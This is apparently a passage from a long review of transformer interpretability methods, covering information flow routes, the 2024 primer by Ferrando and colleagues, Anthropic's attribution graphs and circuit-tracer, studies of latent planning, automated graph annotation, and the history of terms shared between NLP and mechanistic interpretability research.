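During training, the number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General heads rose from 94 to 233, heads for one kind of fact from 8 to 78, and heads for a single fact from 11 to 99. Heads that were general at early checkpoints often remained general in the finished model. The team concludes that the model first develops general heads and later adds specialized ones. Feed-forward blocks mostly stayed general, but the team warns that this could result from the higher threshold and from treating thousands of neurons as one unit.

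Hakimi and colleagues also report that heads for single facts change roles often, based on an overlap of only 0.2 between the set of such heads in the finished model and the set at the previous checkpoint. But that checkpoint came after 200,000 training steps and the finished model after about 652,000, so more than two-thirds of the training took place in between. A head can also gain or lose the role easily, because if an answer has fewer than ten tokens, the head qualifies by appearing in the routes for just one of them, and a tiny change in its score can move it across the threshold. Extracting routes from two checkpoints a few hundred steps apart would show how much of the turnover is noise.

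The team didn't compare the routes with patching because they thought it would take too much compute for 40 checkpoints of this size. They could have run a smaller test by disabling the heads assigned to "Ottawa" in the finished model and checking whether it failed to name Canada's capital but still named Nigeria's. They also couldn't include Pythia, a family of models with many public checkpoints, because its attention and feed-forward blocks run in parallel within each layer, and the routes method requires them to run in sequence.

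*Attention as a Routing Graph* (2026) describes a related method that does include a causal test. It also builds a graph from one forward pass, starting at the answer and working backward for up to four steps. It scores each edge by the attention weight times the length of the value vector, so it is closer to the norms of Kobayashi's group than to ALTI. It then removes the chosen edges and checks whether performance falls clearly more than when it removes the same number of random edges. Repeating this test on the Llama 2 and OLMo routes would show whether they contain anything the model needs. But the test is easy to pass, and information flow routes usually beat random edges in the *MIB* benchmark despite their poor results there.

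## What does the 2024 primer on transformer language models bring together?

By early 2024, researchers had many ways of measuring what attention heads, neurons and connections do, but the notation differed from paper to paper. That April, Javier Ferrando, Gabriele Sarti, Arianna Bisazza and Marta Costa-jussà posted *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, which sets out many of these methods in a single notation. The primer deals mainly with decoder-only models and reports no new experiments.

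The primer groups methods by the question they answer. Some localize behavior by finding the input tokens or model components responsible for a prediction. Others decode information by working out what a model's internal vectors contain. A good explanation usually needs both. In the study of verb agreement in Gemma 2B, for example, patching located an important head, but only further analysis of its output showed that it carried the subject's grammatical number.

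### One equation for heads, tokens and neurons

The residual stream connects the two halves of the primer. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, and many published methods are different ways of grouping the same terms.

A one-layer model without layer normalization or the constant vectors is enough to show this. For each head $h$ and source token $j$, the attention block adds the term $\alpha^h_{n,j}\, x_j W^h_{OV}$ to the stream at the last position $n$. The resulting state is $x^A_n$.

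The feed-forward block adds one term for each neuron. Neuron $u$ multiplies the state $x^A_n$ by its input weights $w^{\text{in}}_u$ and applies a nonlinear function $g$, which gives a single number, its activation $a_u$. It then writes its output vector $w^{\text{out}}_u$, scaled by that number:

$$\text{FFN}(x^A_n) = \sum_u a_u\, w^{\text{out}}_u, \qquad a_u = g\big(x^A_n\, w^{\text{in}}_u\big)$$

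Adding this to the stream and multiplying by $U_w$, the output matrix's column for the word $w$, gives

$$\text{logit}_w = x_n U_w + \sum_h \sum_{j\le n} \alpha^h_{n,j}\, x_j W^h_{OV} U_w + \sum_u a_u\, w^{\text{out}}_u U_w$$

Each term of the double sum is one head's contribution to the logit from one source token, and ALTI-Logit also starts from these terms. Adding up a head's terms over all source tokens gives its total contribution. The last sum is the feed-forward block's contribution, and each of its terms is the contribution of one neuron.

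Suppose the model has read two tokens with the vectors $(5, 0)$ and $(0, 5)$. It has one head, which copies vectors unchanged and gives the tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The state after the attention block is then $(4, 6)$. There are two neurons. Neuron A's activation equals the first coordinate of this state, and its output vector is $(0.5, 0)$. Neuron B's activation equals the second coordinate, and its output vector is $(0, -0.5)$. If $U_w$ is $(1, -1)$, the logit breaks down as follows:

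| Source | Vector added to the stream | Logits for $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Token 2's own vector | (0, 5) | −5 |
| Head, reading token 1 | (4, 0) | 4 |
| Head, reading token 2 | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Neuron A | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Neuron B | (0, −3) | 3 |
| Total | (6, 3) | 3 |

The head contributes 3 logits in total and the feed-forward block 5, but these are only direct contributions. Neuron A is active only because the head copied token 1. Without that copy, the neuron would add nothing either, and the logit would fall from 3 to −3. This drop of 6 is larger than the 4 listed in the table for the head's reading of token 1. Patching measures the full drop, which is one reason to use it even after calculating every term in the sum.

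In a real model, layer normalization comes before the output matrix. The primer explains in an appendix that one can merge the mean subtraction and the learned scale into that matrix, which leaves only the standard deviation to hold fixed.

### Paths through several layers

With more layers, one can also multiply out the equation into paths. If the text has only one token, every attention weight is 1. For a model with two layers, one head in each and no feed-forward blocks, the logit is

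$$x(I + W^1_{OV})(I + W^2_{OV})U_w = xU_w + xW^1_{OV}U_w + xW^2_{OV}U_w + xW^1_{OV}W^2_{OV}U_w$$

The first term goes straight from the token to the output, and the next two each pass through one head. In the last term, the second head takes the first head's output as input. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic worked out this expansion in 2021 and called such a pair of heads a virtual attention head.

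The expansion describes the kind of connection that circuit researchers look for, but a full model has too many paths to list. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can go through any of 12 heads or skip the attention block. That makes $13^{12}$ paths, or about 23 trillion, without counting source positions or feed-forward blocks. ACDC, edge attribution patching and information flow routes all avoid listing paths by scoring edges, which are far fewer.

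### From localizing to decoding

Several decoding methods use the same sum. The logit lens amounts to stopping the addition early. After the attention block in the example, the logit is −5 + 4 − 1 = −2, so the word scores low at that point. The two neurons then raise the logit to 3.

A neuron's entry in the table is also a product of two numbers that belong to different halves of the primer. The first is the neuron's output vector multiplied by $U_w$, which gives 0.5 for both A and B. This number depends only on the model's weights, and calculating it for every word in the vocabulary is decoding, because it shows which words the neuron promotes whenever it is active. The second number is the neuron's activation, which is 4 for A and 6 for B. Multiplying the two numbers is localizing, because it gives each neuron's contribution to this particular prediction, 2 for A and 3 for B.

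Other decoding methods, such as probing, don't follow from the equation. Sparse autoencoders address the problem that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) summarize it as saying that networks represent more features than they have neurons by encoding the features in overlapping combinations of neurons.

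A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites an internal vector $z$ as

$$z \approx b + \sum_k f_k\, d_k$$

where $d_k$ is the direction for feature $k$, $b$ is a constant vector, and training pushes most of the strengths $f_k$ to zero. This is a sum again, so one can multiply each $f_k d_k$ by $U_w$ and ask how many logits the feature adds. However, the autoencoder never reproduces $z$ perfectly, and whatever it misses gets no label.

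### Where the routes fit in

In its discussion of localization, the primer treats context mixing as a form of input attribution, alongside gradients and methods that delete or alter words. A separate part on components covers logit attribution, then causal interventions, then circuits. Interventions capture indirect effects that logit attribution misses, and circuits add the connections between components.

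Ferrando, Sarti and their co-authors then describe three problems with finding circuits by patching: designing the prompts, selecting the subgraph, and self-repair. They present ACDC as a way to automate the selection and gradient methods as a way that needs less computation, while information flow routes avoid the problems of prompt design and self-repair. In the primer's terms, the routes bring a measure from input attribution into the study of circuits.

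The primer makes much the same case for the routes as the paper that introduced them, and Ferrando is the first author of both. The routes have real procedural advantages, but a method can avoid contrastive inputs and self-repair and still select the wrong edges. The routes did poorly on the *MIB* benchmark, which came out in 2025, after the primer's third version, so anyone choosing a method today would benefit from reading the primer and the benchmark together.

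### A catalogue of mechanisms

The later part of the primer collects what researchers had found inside language models, arranged by the component responsible. For attention heads, the notation again does much of the work. Before the softmax, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$x_i\, W^h_{QK}\, x_j^\top$$

apart from a constant scaling factor, where $W^h_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Two matrices thus describe a head. $W_{QK}$ governs where the head attends and $W_{OV}$ governs what it writes there.

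Induction heads show how $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ work together. In a text containing "Harry Potter", a previous-token head records at "Potter" that the preceding word was "Harry". If "Harry" appears again later, the induction head's $W_{QK}$ matches it with that record, so the head attends to "Potter". Its $W_{OV}$ then raises the score of "Potter", which makes the model more likely to predict it next.

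Other heads do something more specific with the word they read. In 2023, Rhys Gould and colleagues described successor heads, which read "Monday" and promote "Tuesday", or read one number and promote the next. Callum McDougall and colleagues found that head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small performs copy suppression. When earlier layers have already raised the score of a word that occurred in the text, this head attends to that word and lowers its score. The head is one of the negative name movers in the Mary-and-John circuit, and copy suppression offers a general explanation for why such a head would lower the right answer's score.

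Voita, Ferrando and Christoforos Nalmpantis found feed-forward neurons in Meta's OPT models that respond to particular tokens and lower those tokens' scores in the next-token prediction. In the largest models, they also found early layers where most neurons never activated on a varied collection of texts.

Some of the mechanisms involve several components. Mor Geva and colleagues studied how a model recalls facts, such as when it completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They proposed that early feed-forward blocks add many facts about the company to the representation of the last token of "Beats Music". In their account, information about the ownership relation moves separately to the end of the sentence, and attention heads in the upper layers then select the fact that fits. They tested this partly by blocking attention between certain positions in different layers and measuring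 how much the probability of the right answer fell.

Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layers picked out by patching hardly predicted which layers were best to edit, so knowing where a fact passes through a model doesn't necessarily tell us where to change it.

The evidence behind these entries varies a lot. Researchers identified some heads only by looking at where they attend, while others have held up under interventions in several models. An arrangement by component lists both kinds together. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work up to mid-2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead aim to state what each method assumes, which claims it supports and how strong those claims are. They point out that changing a behavior by intervening on a model is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism behind it.

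### What later work has overtaken

Research on sparse features has changed the most. Barez and colleagues date the extraction of these features from models with billions of parameters to mid-2024, shortly after the primer first appeared. Their survey has separate discussions of the ways sparse autoencoders fail, such as by learning features that duplicate each other, split into narrower ones or differ when researchers retrain the autoencoder from another random start.

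The primer also covers transcoders and cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder imitates a feed-forward block using features, only a few of which are active at any one time. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can write to several later layers. Researchers can replace a model's feed-forward blocks with such a network and look for circuits among the features of the resulting replacement model. Samuel Marks and colleagues had already built circuits from sparse features in March 2024, but the circuits in the primer's main examples consist of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks.

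The equation holds after this change because the residual stream is still a sum, with a feature's output vector in place of a neuron's. For the same reason, the sections on the logit lens and logit attribution are less dated than the advice on how to find a circuit.

The primer also lists software for these methods, including TransformerLens and Inseq, which Sarti led. The tools have changed since then, and such a list goes out of date quickly. Meta's transparency tool, for example, has been neglected.

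### The tutorial in Malta

Less than six weeks before the primer, Mohebbi and colleagues taught some of the same material in a three-hour tutorial in St. Julian's, Malta, with notebooks that participants could run. Their narrower thesis was that gradients and word deletion, which work on almost any kind of neural network, have serious shortcomings when applied to transformers, and that methods built around the architecture are more promising. They covered measures of context mixing and causal methods for finding the subnetwork behind a task, both of which the primer would describe as localizing behavior.

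The primer covers both general and transformer-specific methods, and later results support this inclusive approach. DecompX, which follows the architecture closely, did better than integrated gradients on text classifiers. But the strongest single method in the main *MIB* comparison was EAP-IG. Michael Hanna, one of the tutorial's five presenters, had helped develop it that same spring. EAP-IG draws on both traditions by applying a general gradient technique to the edges of a transformer's graph.

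### A survey written from AI safety

Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves were at the University of Amsterdam, like three of the tutorial's presenters, but they approached the subject from AI safety. They want to understand models to keep them aligned with human values and prevent catastrophes. They also discuss how the same knowledge might make AI more capable or serve harmful uses. The primer is mainly a technical introduction and doesn't depend on that safety motive.

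They divide interpretability into four approaches:

- Behavioral methods compare inputs with outputs.
- Attributional methods trace an output to parts of the input, using gradients.
- Concept-based methods search internal vectors for high-level ideas such as honesty.
- Mechanistic interpretability aims to specify the whole computation, ideally in something as explicit as pseudocode.

Bereska and Gavves write that attribution methods probe deeper than purely behavioral ones but still neglect the model's internal architecture. That criticism is fair for a method that reports only a gradient for each input word, but not for ALTI or Value Zeroing, which measure what happens inside each layer. Their four categories also leave no obvious place for context mixing. The primer instead presents both attribution and circuit analysis as ways of localizing behavior.

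The works also differ in how they sort methods. Bereska and Gavves class the logit lens and sparse autoencoders as observation and patching as intervention. By that standard, information flow routes are an observational method, but the primer groups them with patching because both localize behavior. The primer's grouping makes it easier to see which methods could replace each other, while Bereska and Gavves's makes it easier to see what kind of evidence each method provides, which matters a great deal for the routes.

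The meaning of "circuit" also varies somewhat. Bereska and Gavves define a circuit as features and the weights that connect them. The circuits for the two test tasks consist of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, though Bereska and Gavves mention both circuits as examples.

Their survey also discusses hypotheses about models in general at greater length. One is universality, the idea that different networks arrive at similar features and circuits. They consider the evidence better for a weak version, in which models share only the underlying principles, than for a strong version, in which the same features and circuits always appear. Another hypothesis is that a model trained hard enough to predict text will simulate the processes that produced it. Safety researchers want interpretability to answer questions of this sort, which neither attribution scores nor a circuit for a single task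 could settle.

### How widely do people use the primer?

Bereska and Gavves mention the primer as a concise technical introduction that appeared at about the same time as their own review. Since they were working in parallel, this shows that they recognized the primer but not that it influenced them. Barez and colleagues provide better evidence of influence. Two years later, they include the primer in a short list of surveys that they build on, and describe it as a guide to the inner workings and known mechanisms of transformer language models.

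Even so, a place on that list does not mean that the primer's notation or its division of the field has been adopted. Barez and colleagues organize their survey differently, and they require mechanistic analysis to engage with a model's internals and to support causal claims through interventions. Information flow routes meet only the first requirement unless someone also tests them by intervening. Barez and colleagues accept that descriptive methods can supply targets for such tests, which is a modest but realistic role for the routes.

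The evidence of use in teaching is clearer for the Malta tutorial than for the primer. Wiegreffe (2024), in *Explanation in the Era of LLMs*, a tutorial at the North American computational linguistics conference, pointed her audience to the Malta tutorial's website, slides and recording. This is only one slide, and the primer had been out for only about seven weeks by then. Course syllabuses from 2025 and 2026 would better show whether the primer has become a standard text, as would papers that adopt its equations instead of just citing it among other surveys.

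## How do the attribution graphs of 2025 and 2026 compare with the routes?

Information flow routes treat a whole feed-forward block as one edge. They can show that a block added a lot to the stream at the word "Dallas", but not whether it added something about Texas or about cities in general. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic split these blocks into much smaller parts that people can often name, and they call the result an attribution graph. Like the routes, an attribution graph explains a prediction on a single prompt by working backward from the output.

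### Replacing the feed-forward blocks

The method imitates the feed-forward blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream in one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. If $a^{k}$ lists the activations of the features in layer $k$, the imitation of the block in layer $l$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{k \le l} W^{k \to l}\, a^{k}$$

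where $W^{k \to l}$ holds what each feature writes. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalizes active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it promotes.

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the feed-forward blocks of an 18-layer research model with the transcoder, the top prediction stayed the same on only half of the test prompts, though they had left out the easiest ones. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and position, as fixed vectors called error nodes. They also hold the attention weights and normalization denominators at their values from the original run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original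 model on that prompt, but may still compute that output differently.

### The score of one edge

With all of this fixed, one feature affects the input of a later feature in a strictly linear way. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the score

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the effect of one unit of it on the target's input. Edges to a logit work in the same way.

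Suppose a "Texas" feature at the word "Dallas" has an activation of 4 and writes the vector $(1, 0.5)$ for each unit of activation. A head at the end of the prompt gives this position an attention weight of 0.5 and copies vectors unchanged. A later feature, "say Austin", reads the stream by multiplying it by $(2, -1)$. Leaving normalization aside,

$$w_{s \to t} = 0.5 \times \big(1 \times 2 + 0.5 \times (-1)\big) = 0.75, \qquad A_{s \to t} = 4 \times 0.75 = 3$$

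If the other edges into "say Austin" add up to −0.5, its total input is 2.5. If that exceeds the feature's threshold, its activation is also 2.5. Without the "Texas" feature, the input would be −0.5 and "say Austin" would stay off.

This score depends on which inputs the target responds to, which the routes don't take into account. A vector of $(10, 20)$ would have no effect on "say Austin", because $10 \times 2 - 20 = 0$. ALTI might still give that vector a large share of the state.

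### Choosing which edges to keep

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every score and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to one. They then multiply these shares along each path to the output and add up the paths. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of rescaled scores, the total influence of every node on every other is

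$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

Attribution graphs calculate influence in a way very similar to attention rollout, with features in place of tokens. By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This usually leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

Anthropic's program multiplies each edge's share by the influence of the node it enters, while the routes use the share alone. The routes can therefore keep a path of four edges, each with a share of 0.12, and drop a direct edge into the top node with a share of 0.09. In Anthropic's program, the four edges on the path score 0.12, 0.014, 0.0017 and 0.0002, so the direct edge, at 0.09, ranks second. Multiplying gives a better idea of how much each part contributed to the output, but it makes the early steps of a long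 mechanism easier to lose.

### Five differences

| | Information flow routes | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | States of the residual stream | Transcoder features, input tokens, error nodes and output tokens |
| Edge score | Closeness to the state that the edge feeds into | Linear effect on a feature's input or a logit |
| Sign | Never negative | Positive or negative, but pruning ignores it |
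| Output token | Plays no part in the scores | The graph starts from the logits of particular tokens |
| Check by intervention | None in the original study | Suppressing or swapping features in the original model |

The attribution graph's nodes are more informative than those of the routes, but the graph requires training a transcoder first, whereas the routes need no training. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU, and one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version about 3,844 hours.

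The routes also have an advantage for questions about heads. They score each head separately, while an attribution graph adds up everything that passes between two features, whichever heads carried it. If two heads carried the "Texas" vector to the end of the prompt, the graph would still have one edge. Someone looking for the name movers in the Mary-and-John task would have to split the graph's edges into the contributions of each head.

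Signs and output tokens matter most when a model chooses between answers. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has positive edges from basketball features to the "basketball" logit and negative ones to the "football" logit, while the routes would be the same for either word.

But an attribution graph normally includes only active features, so it can miss the effect of switching a feature off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are inactive when the prompt contains a familiar name. Anthropic's researchers found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. They expect to need such pairs in many future studies, so attribution graphs don't entirely remove the need for contrastive prompts either.

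### Testing the graphs

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph contains a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", along with a shortcut. To test the path, the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model. This weakened the "Texas" features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

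These experiments are much better evidence than a high score, but they are easier to pass than they look. The researchers keep the attention weights fixed during many of them, so suppressing a feature is almost bound to have the predicted effect on the features it feeds directly. The informative effects are those further along, such as the change in the final answer when the researchers suppress "Dallas". The researchers also often have to push a feature to a negative multiple of its normal value, because setting it to zero changes too little.

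Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically, switching off every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measuring the change in later features. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. However, when they disturbed the original and replacement models in the same way, the two diverged more with each layer. The graphs are therefore more trustworthy for influence over a few layers than over many.

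Lindsey and colleagues write that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so we can't treat the published examples as typical. The 0.72 is also not comparable with the routes' poor results in *MIB*, because *MIB* tested whole circuits.

### Why did the head attend there?

Both methods treat the attention weights as given, so neither shows why a head attends to a particular token. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that a head attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it, which is how an induction head works. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the "B" in the prompt without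 showing how the model determined that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless".

They propose splitting up the attention score itself. If the vector at each position is a sum of features, $x_i = \sum_a q_a$ and $x_j = \sum_b k_b$, then

$$x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^\top = \sum_{a,b} q_a W_{QK}\, k_b^\top$$

Each term belongs to a pair of features. In the example, one would expect a large term for the pair "this word is Aunt" at the current position and "the previous word was Aunt" at "Sally". The difficulty is that 235 features at each position give about 55,000 pairs for a single head, and the behavior may be spread over several heads.

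Other researchers had already multiplied sparse features through the query and key matrices to explain where heads attend. Edge attribution patching and UNPACK, the method from Leiden, work with whole components. Both can attribute a change in a later head's attention to a component, but neither identifies the feature responsible.

### Influence or convergence?

The two kinds of graph have much in common, but Anthropic probably arrived at the similar approach independently rather than borrowing from Ferrando and Voita. *Circuit Tracing* does mention "information flow analysis", a description that fits the routes, in a list of automatic methods for finding circuits. But Ameisen and colleagues say that their method most resembles transcoder research by Dunefsky and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues, and they credit the idea of freezing attention to the framework that Anthropic published in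 2021. Once the attention weights are fixed, a transformer is mostly sums, and tracing those sums backward is an obvious thing to try.

Michael Hanna is a more direct link. He helped develop EAP-IG before becoming an Anthropic Fellow. According to Anthropic, he and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the company's open-source library for finding circuits, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors.

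### *circuit-tracer* and the study of planning

The library, *circuit-tracer*, computes an attribution graph for any model that has suitable transcoders. It displays the graph in a browser, where the user can label and group features. The user can also set features to chosen values and see how the output changes. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organizations replicated and extended the method, with Hanna among the main contributors.

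Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used the library to test whether the Qwen-3 models plan ahead. They count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that both causes it to write that word and shapes the words that come before it. Being able to predict the later word from the model's activations is not enough.

In their simplest test, the model continues "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", it has to anticipate "accountant". All five models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, chose "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, but only the largest did as well on "an". The two smallest always chose "a".

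The graphs for the 14-billion-parameter model contained "accountant" features that fed into features for "say an". Hanna and Ameisen set such planning features to zero on prompts where a model had succeeded, which hurt performance on "an". Multiplying them by five on prompts where a model had failed improved performance on "an" a lot, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect on "a", presumably because the models choose "a" by default.

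The researchers also considered a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" features raise the score of "an" directly. When they froze all other features, the interventions had a much weaker effect, so the intermediate "say an" features seem to matter.

Longer planning was harder to find. In Lindsey and colleagues' best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and writes a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, and changing them there changed the ending. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen models 985 first lines. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often chose the rhyme early, but even they didn't shape the rest of the line to fit it.

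*Planning or Improvisation* (2026) tested the poetry result on other open models and found no effect at the line break in any of them. This doesn't refute the finding for Claude. However, the steering effects varied in size by six orders of magnitude between transcoders, so their size can't reliably measure how much a model plans. In one case, injecting a different feature changed the effect from a factor of 3.5 to 33,860.

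### Two hours per graph

The *circuit-tracer* graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma 2 2B typically has between 600 and 5,000 features. Someone still has to work out what these features mean and sort similar ones into groups called supernodes, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". This takes an experienced person one to two hours per graph.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini for this job. The model first describes each feature from texts that activate it, then sorts the descriptions into groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with around 585 features. The model found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. In two of the other three, the right features were in the graph but the model missed them.

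Patel and colleagues also compared the groups with human ones on 15 graphs. Another language model read a description of each group, then had to pick out texts that activate the group's features. It was right 82.1% of the time for GPT-5 mini's groups of the 100 most influential features and 81.8% of the time for the human groups. When it had to recognize a member of the group from its description, the scores were 83.1% for the automatic groups and 66.6% for the human ones. But GPT-5 mini had formed its groups from such descriptions, so that test favors it. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the known mechanism.

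*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) uses fixed rules to group features by how they respond to several related prompts. For example, one feature looked like a detector for the word "is" because it was most active on that word in the Dallas prompt. On the other prompts, it was active on whatever word came just before "capital", so the rules labeled it "say capital". A stronger test is whether the groups do what their labels suggest.

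Birardi and Paulo then tried to make Gemma 2 2B answer "Austin" to questions about the 49 other states by suppressing features for the original state and strengthening those for Texas. This worked for 40 states with their own feature groups for Texas, 38 with human-made groups, and none with random features. Choosing features only by their influence in the graph worked for at most six states, so a high influence score alone is a poor guide to what a feature does. Birardi and Paulo let the attention weights change during these experiments, which makes the test harder than Anthropic's usual one.

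A swap counted as successful if any of several combinations of groups worked, after a search for a suitable strength, but the random features were tested the same way. The method also worked less well elsewhere, succeeding for 72.8% of all pairs of states but only 18.9% of pairs in a test about painters' first names.

### What the toolkits include

Transcoder graphs and the older circuit methods still have largely separate software. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT, a library of 13 methods for finding circuits, in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The six methods they have tested on several model families include ACDC, EAP and the recommended default, EAP-IG. None of the 13 builds a graph of transcoder features.

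One of the seven less-tested methods is called "eap-ifr" and is probably a version of information flow routes. CircuitKIT lists it as needing contrastive prompts, which would be an important difference from the original. Seth and colleagues have validated it only on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2.

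## What did NLP analysis research add to the vocabulary of mechanistic interpretability?

CircuitKIT's label "eap-ifr" joins the abbreviations for edge attribution patching, which came from circuit researchers, and information flow routes, which came from NLP. NLP researchers also supplied several terms that people now use when testing circuits, such as "faithfulness" and "indirect effect", though they had borrowed most of them from statistics or other parts of machine learning. "Context mixing" seems to be their own term, but it has spread much less.

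### Two communities and one word

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". The strict technical sense covers research that identifies causal steps between a network's input and its output, while the loose technical sense covers any study of a model's internals. People also use the term for any work by the community of researchers who came to the subject through AI safety, or for interpretability research as a whole.

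Information flow routes count as mechanistic interpretability in the loose technical sense but not the strict one, because the method doesn't test causes. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers to a community by how their lead authors entered the field, but the border between the communities was evidently hard to draw. Saphra and Wiegreffe count the work on information flow routes and the primer as NLP research inspired by circuits, yet they list Michael Hanna's 2024 work on the mechanistic side, although he was at an Amsterdam institute for logic and language.

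Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of posts that OpenAI researchers began in 2020. He wanted to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. Many of his former colleagues at Google Brain distrusted these maps. In computer vision, the two approaches used different methods. But in 2021 the research moved to language models, where NLP researchers had been examining internal vectors, neurons and attention for several years. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newcomers continued this work and mainly brought a different culture.

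Until mid-2023, the newcomers working on mechanistic interpretability published mostly on blogs, forums and chat servers, where many NLP researchers never saw their work. When they turned to academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers ignored earlier results. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, wrote that one paper did not engage with about five years of research on its topics.

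Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the NLP side, and much of their evidence for the quarrel is posts by NLP researchers, but the dates support them. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes an NLP interpretability community that formed after the mechanistic one, but the first BlackboxNLP workshop was in 2018, two years before Olah's term appeared in public. *Unboxing the Black Box* also claims that academics have not broadly adopted the word "mechanistic", which is hard to reconcile with what BlackboxNLP has done since.

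In 2023, the workshop's organizers invited mechanistic researchers to a panel about the divide. Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, conceded that his community's new interest in academic conferences had not extended to specialized NLP venues. Two years later, the workshop ran its competition on finding circuits, which Arad and colleagues presented as a way to measure progress in mechanistic interpretability. By then the workshop had clearly adopted the term, but only three teams entered the circuit track.

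Belinkov's work shows how much the groups overlap. He co-wrote the 2020 study that brought causal mediation analysis to language models, the EAP-IG paper, the *MIB* benchmark and the report on the 2025 competition.

### Seven terms

Some of the terms go back to particular papers. Jacovi and Goldberg discussed what "faithfulness" should mean and how to test it in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues measured "indirect effects" in language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). Brunner and colleagues wrote about "token mixing" in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), two years before Kobayashi and colleagues calculated a "context-mixing ratio".

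| Term | Early use | What it let researchers say | Use in circuit research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context mixing | "Token mixing" in 2019, "context-mixing ratio" in 2021 | How much a layer blends tokens, as opposed to where it attends | Some papers cite the methods but use other words |
| Input and component attribution | Saliency maps in computer vision | Whether a score belongs to a word or to a part of the model | EAP applies a formula for input words to edges |
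| Contrastive explanation | Yin and Neubig, 2022 | Why the model chose one word over another | Logit differences do the same job |
| Faithfulness | A 1985 paper, then Jacovi and Goldberg in NLP | That a convincing explanation can be wrong about the model | Standard test of a circuit |
| Causal mediation and indirect effect | Statistics, then Vig and colleagues in NLP | How much of an effect passes through one component | Standard experiment, usually under the name "activation patching" |
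| Functional names for heads | Studies of BERT and translation models, 2019 | What a head does | Induction heads, name movers |
| Information flow | An ordinary phrase, common in NLP papers by 2020 | How a word's influence reaches the output | *MIB* uses it to explain what edges are |

### Attribution, contrast and the names of heads

It is useful to distinguish input attribution from component attribution because the same gradient formula can score a word or, as in edge attribution patching (EAP), a part of the model. Olah had chosen the name "mechanistic interpretability" to separate the field from gradient attribution, but Nanda and others brought gradient attribution back into it with EAP.

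*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still separates attribution from circuit analysis because they differ in how useful they are to non-specialists. Someone who wants to know how a chatbot used a document can understand highlighted words, but most users can't understand findings about neurons and attention heads.

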